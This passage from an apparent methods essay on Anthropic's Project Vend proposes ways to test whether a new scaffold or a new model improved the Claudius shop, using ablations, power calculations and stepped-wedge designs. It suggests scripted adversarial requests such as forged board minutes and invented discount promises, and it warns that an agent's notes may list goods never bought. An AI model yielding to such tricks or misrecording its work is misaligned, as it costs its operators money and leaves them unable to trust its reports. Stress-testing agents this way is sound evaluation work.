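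Running the scaffold without a language model would also help. In one test of data collection, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found that the scaffold itself retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script scored 96.8. If a script could also run the shop at a profit with the phase-two scaffold, success with Sonnet 3.7 would support the sufficiency claim but provide little evidence about the model's own abilities.

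### Whether anyone can still run Sonnet 3.7

Most researchers probably can't run Sonnet 3.7 anymore. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired it on its own platform on 19 February 2026, and requests to retired models fail. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gives a shutdown date of 11 May 2026. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists 13 November 2026 for its Mumbai and London regions, after which a customer needs a private arrangement with Anthropic.

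Access to Sonnet 4.5 is also ending. Anthropic retired it on 30 November 2026, and AWS no longer accepts new customers for it and plans to end access on 8 April 2027.

Anthropic itself could still run the experiment. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promises to keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. But Anthropic calls Claudius a "modified version of Claude". If it changed the model itself as well as the instructions and tools, the experiment would need that version, which the promise may not cover.

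Without Sonnet 3.7, nobody can directly test the diagnosis or the sufficiency claim. A researcher could instead compare two models that Anthropic still offers, such as Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.5. This would show whether an older model can benefit from the phase-two scaffold, but Sonnet 3.7 might have ignored tools that Sonnet 4.6 uses well. The improvement claim is easier to test for now because it needs only Sonnet 4.5 with the old scaffold.

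The test would have been easier in 2025. Anthropic announced on 28 October that it would retire Sonnet 3.7, but the model still had nine weeks left on the company's platform when the phase-two report came out on 18 December.

### How many runs each shop needs

Suppose the final balance has a standard deviation of $1,500, which roughly measures how far a typical run lies from the average. This figure is invented, but Andon Labs' published spreads for three models on Vending-Bench 2 range from $1,074 to $2,094, if those are standard deviations. A common rule for the number of runs needed in each of two shops is

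n = 16 × variance / difference²

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the difference is the smallest one the operator wants to detect reliably. With n runs in each shop, the difference between their averages has a standard error of the standard deviation times √(2/n). If the real difference is about 2.8 standard errors, the experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8², or about 16, times the variance divided by the square of the difference.

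Detecting a difference of $1,000 therefore takes 16 × 2,250,000 / 1,000,000 = 36 runs per shop, or 144 for all four. Five runs per shop can reliably detect only differences of about $2,700 or more. When Andon Labs raised the starting cash in *Vending-Bench* from $500 to $2,500, sales over five runs increased slightly but varied too much for a clear conclusion.

The number also depends on which effect the operator wants to measure.

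| Effect | Runs per shop to detect $1,000 | Smallest effect detectable with five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, averaged over both models | 18 | $1,900 |
| Scaffold, with Sonnet 3.7 only | 36 | $2,700 |
| Interaction between model and scaffold | 72 | $3,800 |

The interaction is the difference between the two scaffold effects, so it contains the random error of all four shops. The average effect uses the same four shops, but halving the sum of the two effects also halves the error. The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect. The number of runs needed increases with the square of the standard error, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many runs. Detecting a smaller interaction takes even more, and the $500 interaction in world C would take 288 runs per shop.

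Pairing runs could reduce the number needed. In a simulation that draws its random events from a seed (a number that fixes the sequence), each of the four shops can face the same weather and demand. If the balances in paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, half as many runs are enough. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because one different order early in the year can lead two agents to run very different businesses.

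Averages can also hide failures. One of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs on the original Vending-Bench did very well, but the other four failed within days. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, GPT-4o came fifth by average score but scored zero in its worst case, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never fell below 0.787 out of 1. The operator should also report the worst run and the share of runs that lost money. If the new scaffold cut that share from 80 to 20 per cent, about a dozen runs per shop would probably be enough to detect the change, but detecting a fall from 60 to 40 per cent would take about 100 runs per shop.

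### Changing one thing at a time in the real shops

In a stepped-wedge design, every site starts without the change and receives it on a different date, in random order. For example, the operator could add the manager agent to one office every three weeks.

| Office | Weeks 1–3 | Weeks 4–6 | Weeks 7–9 | Weeks 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | Off | On | On | On |
| San Francisco | Off | Off | On | On |
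| New York | Off | Off | Off | On |

Suppose London gives 30 discounts a week before it gets the manager and 12 a week afterward. Over the same period, the other two offices each go from 30 to 24 without a manager, perhaps because customers everywhere are getting tired of asking. London's discounts would probably have fallen by 6 anyway, so the manager's estimated effect is a fall of 12, not 18. The offices don't have to start at the same level, because the calculation uses each office's change from its own starting level.

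This works only if customers in all three offices lose interest at about the same speed. That is doubtful, because staff in San Francisco had been testing Claudius for months before the other offices got a machine. The operator could reduce the problem by waiting until the novelty has worn off everywhere.

Three offices also allow only six orders for introducing the manager, so even if the manager had no effect, the order that makes it look best would come up one time in six. Four offices allow 24 orders and five allow 120. San Francisco's second machine doesn't count as another office, because the same people can use both machines.

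Each office would need its own copy of Claudius with separate notes. If one agent ran all three shops, what the manager told it about London could change how it treated customers in New York. The model and the rest of the scaffold would also have to stay the same. Testing four changes one after another, at 12 weeks each, would take 48 weeks. Sonnet 4.5 was publicly available on Anthropic's platform for 14 months, so a trial that started soon after its release could have finished within that period.

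An on-off design is faster for changes that are easy to undo. The operator divides the calendar into pairs of weeks and tosses a coin to decide which week in each pair has the manager. The operator compares each office with itself, so differences between offices matter little. Customers' interest should also change little from one week to the next.

Suppose discounts fall by one a week because customers are losing interest, and the manager has no effect. If six weeks without a manager were followed by six weeks with one, the weekly average would be 6 discounts lower with the manager. In the on-off design, each pair of weeks would differ by one discount in a random direction, so the differences would tend to cancel out. Twelve weeks also allow 64 possible schedules, so a chance match between the schedule and the discounts is much less likely than with three offices in a stepped wedge.

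The operator could switch the model in the same way, or choose one of the four combinations of model and scaffold at random each week. A laser etcher or a new product line is less suited to switching, because customers will keep asking for engraved cubes after the operator removes the etcher.

### When one week affects the next

An on-off test can give the wrong answer if the effect of one week carries over into the next. Suppose Claudius gives 30 discounts a week without the manager and 18 with it. If Claudius writes the manager's rules in its notes and keeps half of the improvement when the manager is off, it will give 24 discounts in those weeks. The manager will then seem to prevent 6 discounts a week instead of 12.

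Discounts and credits promised in one week but used in another can also distort the comparison. Claudius might promise a discount on Friday that the customer uses on Monday, after the manager has taken over. Or the manager might grant store credit that the customer spends in a week without the manager, which would make the manager appear to cost less than it did. The operator should count each discount or credit in the week when an agent promised it.

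Erasing all of Claudius's notes at every switch would make it forget open orders and break promises to people who had already paid. It would be better to keep orders, payments and promises in a shared record and save separate policy notes for weeks with and without the manager. Longer periods, or leaving the first days after each switch out of the analysis, would also help. The operator shouldn't announce the schedule, or customers may save their requests for a lenient week.

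The stepped-wedge design has less of this problem because it never removes the manager. But Claudius may need time to adjust to a new manager, so the first week's results could differ from the long-term effect.

### What to measure

The operator should choose the main measures, the number of runs and the end date before the round starts. Otherwise it is too easy to stop after a good month or to emphasise whichever figure improved. The most important measure for a shop is its profit after all the costs of running it:

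profit = sales − goods − refunds − store credit − human labour − model fees

Suppose a shop sells goods for $900 that cost it $500, for an apparent profit of $400. If it also gave $60 in refunds and $40 in store credit, needed six hours of help at $25 an hour and spent $50 on the model, it made only $100. If store credit counts as a cost when the shop grants it, later purchases with that credit should count as ordinary sales, so that the cost doesn't appear twice. Andon Labs charges a fee for physical help, which puts a price on that labour, but the operator should also count any hours staff spent rescuing the agents.

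The operator should record how many discounts customers request as well as how many Claudius grants. If customers had asked 100 times before the manager arrived and 20 times afterwards, and Claudius had agreed to 30 per cent of requests in both periods, discounts would have fallen from 30 to 6. That matches the 80 per cent fall at Anthropic, but Claudius would have been just as likely to agree to a request as before. The operator should also record the dollar value of refunds, credits and gifts, since an agent can give fewer discounts and still give away more money in other ways.

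A standard set of scripted adversarial requests would show whether the agent has become harder to fool even if real customers stop trying. Scripts could include an invented promise of a discount, forged minutes of a board meeting and a vote on behalf of a whole department. The operator could send them to a copy of the agent with the same notes and open orders, so a successful trick would not affect the shop's profit. The operator could also restart copies from the moment before a real mistake, many times with each combination of model and scaffold, to test what caused it.

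These results should be kept separate from those for ordinary trading. *AhaBench* (2026) separates the two in a simulated vending business, with one setting for normal trade and another that adds refunds, phishing, machine faults and late deliveries. People who write the agent's prompts shouldn't see all the scripts in advance, or they may write a rule against each one. Fixed scripts also can't adapt as a determined journalist can over 140 messages, so human testers should get a limited time to try their own tricks.

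Staff should log every intervention, including the time, what the agent was about to do, what they did instead and how long it took. If they block a purchase, the log should include the loss it would have caused. Without this log, a shop could seem to improve because its staff had become more watchful. Staff should also follow a written rule about when to step in, and ideally the person who approves purchases shouldn't know which version of the agent is running.

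A measure chosen in advance can still be a bad one. The original scoring system in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* gave a set of made-up records 0.987 out of 1, the same score as the correct records. A planned test seemed to confirm the researchers' prediction under that system, but the effect disappeared when they compared the same runs with the true answers. For a shop, the figures should come from bank records and stock counts, because an agent's notes may list goods it never bought.

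### How to read a finished round

A reader can judge most claims about an upgraded agent with a few questions:

1. Did the operators ever change the model without the scaffold, or the scaffold without the model?
2. Did they choose their measures and the length of the round before seeing the results?
3. Is the difference large compared with the variation between runs or weeks?
4. Does the profit include refunds, credits, labour and rescues?
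5. Did customers make the same kinds of requests, about as often, before and after the change?

The answers limit how strongly the operators can state their conclusion. In every row but the last, the table assumes the differences are too large to be due to chance.

| Result | Strongest justified wording |
|---|---|
| The model and scaffold changed together, and profits rose | The upgraded shop did better than the old one. |
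| Sonnet 3.7 usually loses money with the old scaffold and makes a profit with the new one | The missing scaffold probably caused the loss, and adding it would probably have been enough. |
| Sonnet 3.7 loses less with the new scaffold but still loses money | The missing scaffold made the loss worse. |
| The new scaffold helps Sonnet 4.5 but not Sonnet 3.7 | The scaffold improved phase two, but its absence did not cause the phase-one loss. |
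| Sonnet 4.5 makes the same profit with either scaffold, and Sonnet 3.7 loses the same amount with either | The new model produced the improvement. |
| The difference is smaller than the round could reliably detect | The round could not tell whether the change helped. |

Conclusions drawn from a simulation should be labeled as such. Switching the manager on and off in a real shop can provide evidence about its effect with the current model, but not about how Sonnet 3.7 would have done with the manager.

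### Is this too much for an exploratory demonstration?

Anthropic calls Project Vend "a free-form experiment", and one could object that such strict methods would have ruined it. Its staff discovered all-night conversations about eternal transcendence and a plan to bet on onion prices, neither of which anyone would have listed as an outcome in advance. A fixed scaffold would also have forced them to leave obvious faults in place for months. It makes sense to keep changing the scaffold if the aim is to find out what can go wrong.

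This is a good reason to explore first, but exploration can't establish why the shop improved. Anthropic could have reported only that the shop did better after many changes. Instead, it suggested that a lack of scaffolding explains the early failures. Other developers may spend money based on that claim, so it deserves a proper test.

Keeping dated copies of the scaffold and a log of interventions takes little extra work and doesn't stop anyone from experimenting. The 144 simulation runs would cost roughly $117,000 at the GPT-6 Astra price of about $810 per simulated year, although the fees for the Sonnet models may be quite different. Testing only the diagnosis would take 72 runs, all with Sonnet 3.7, and the real shops could carry on as before.
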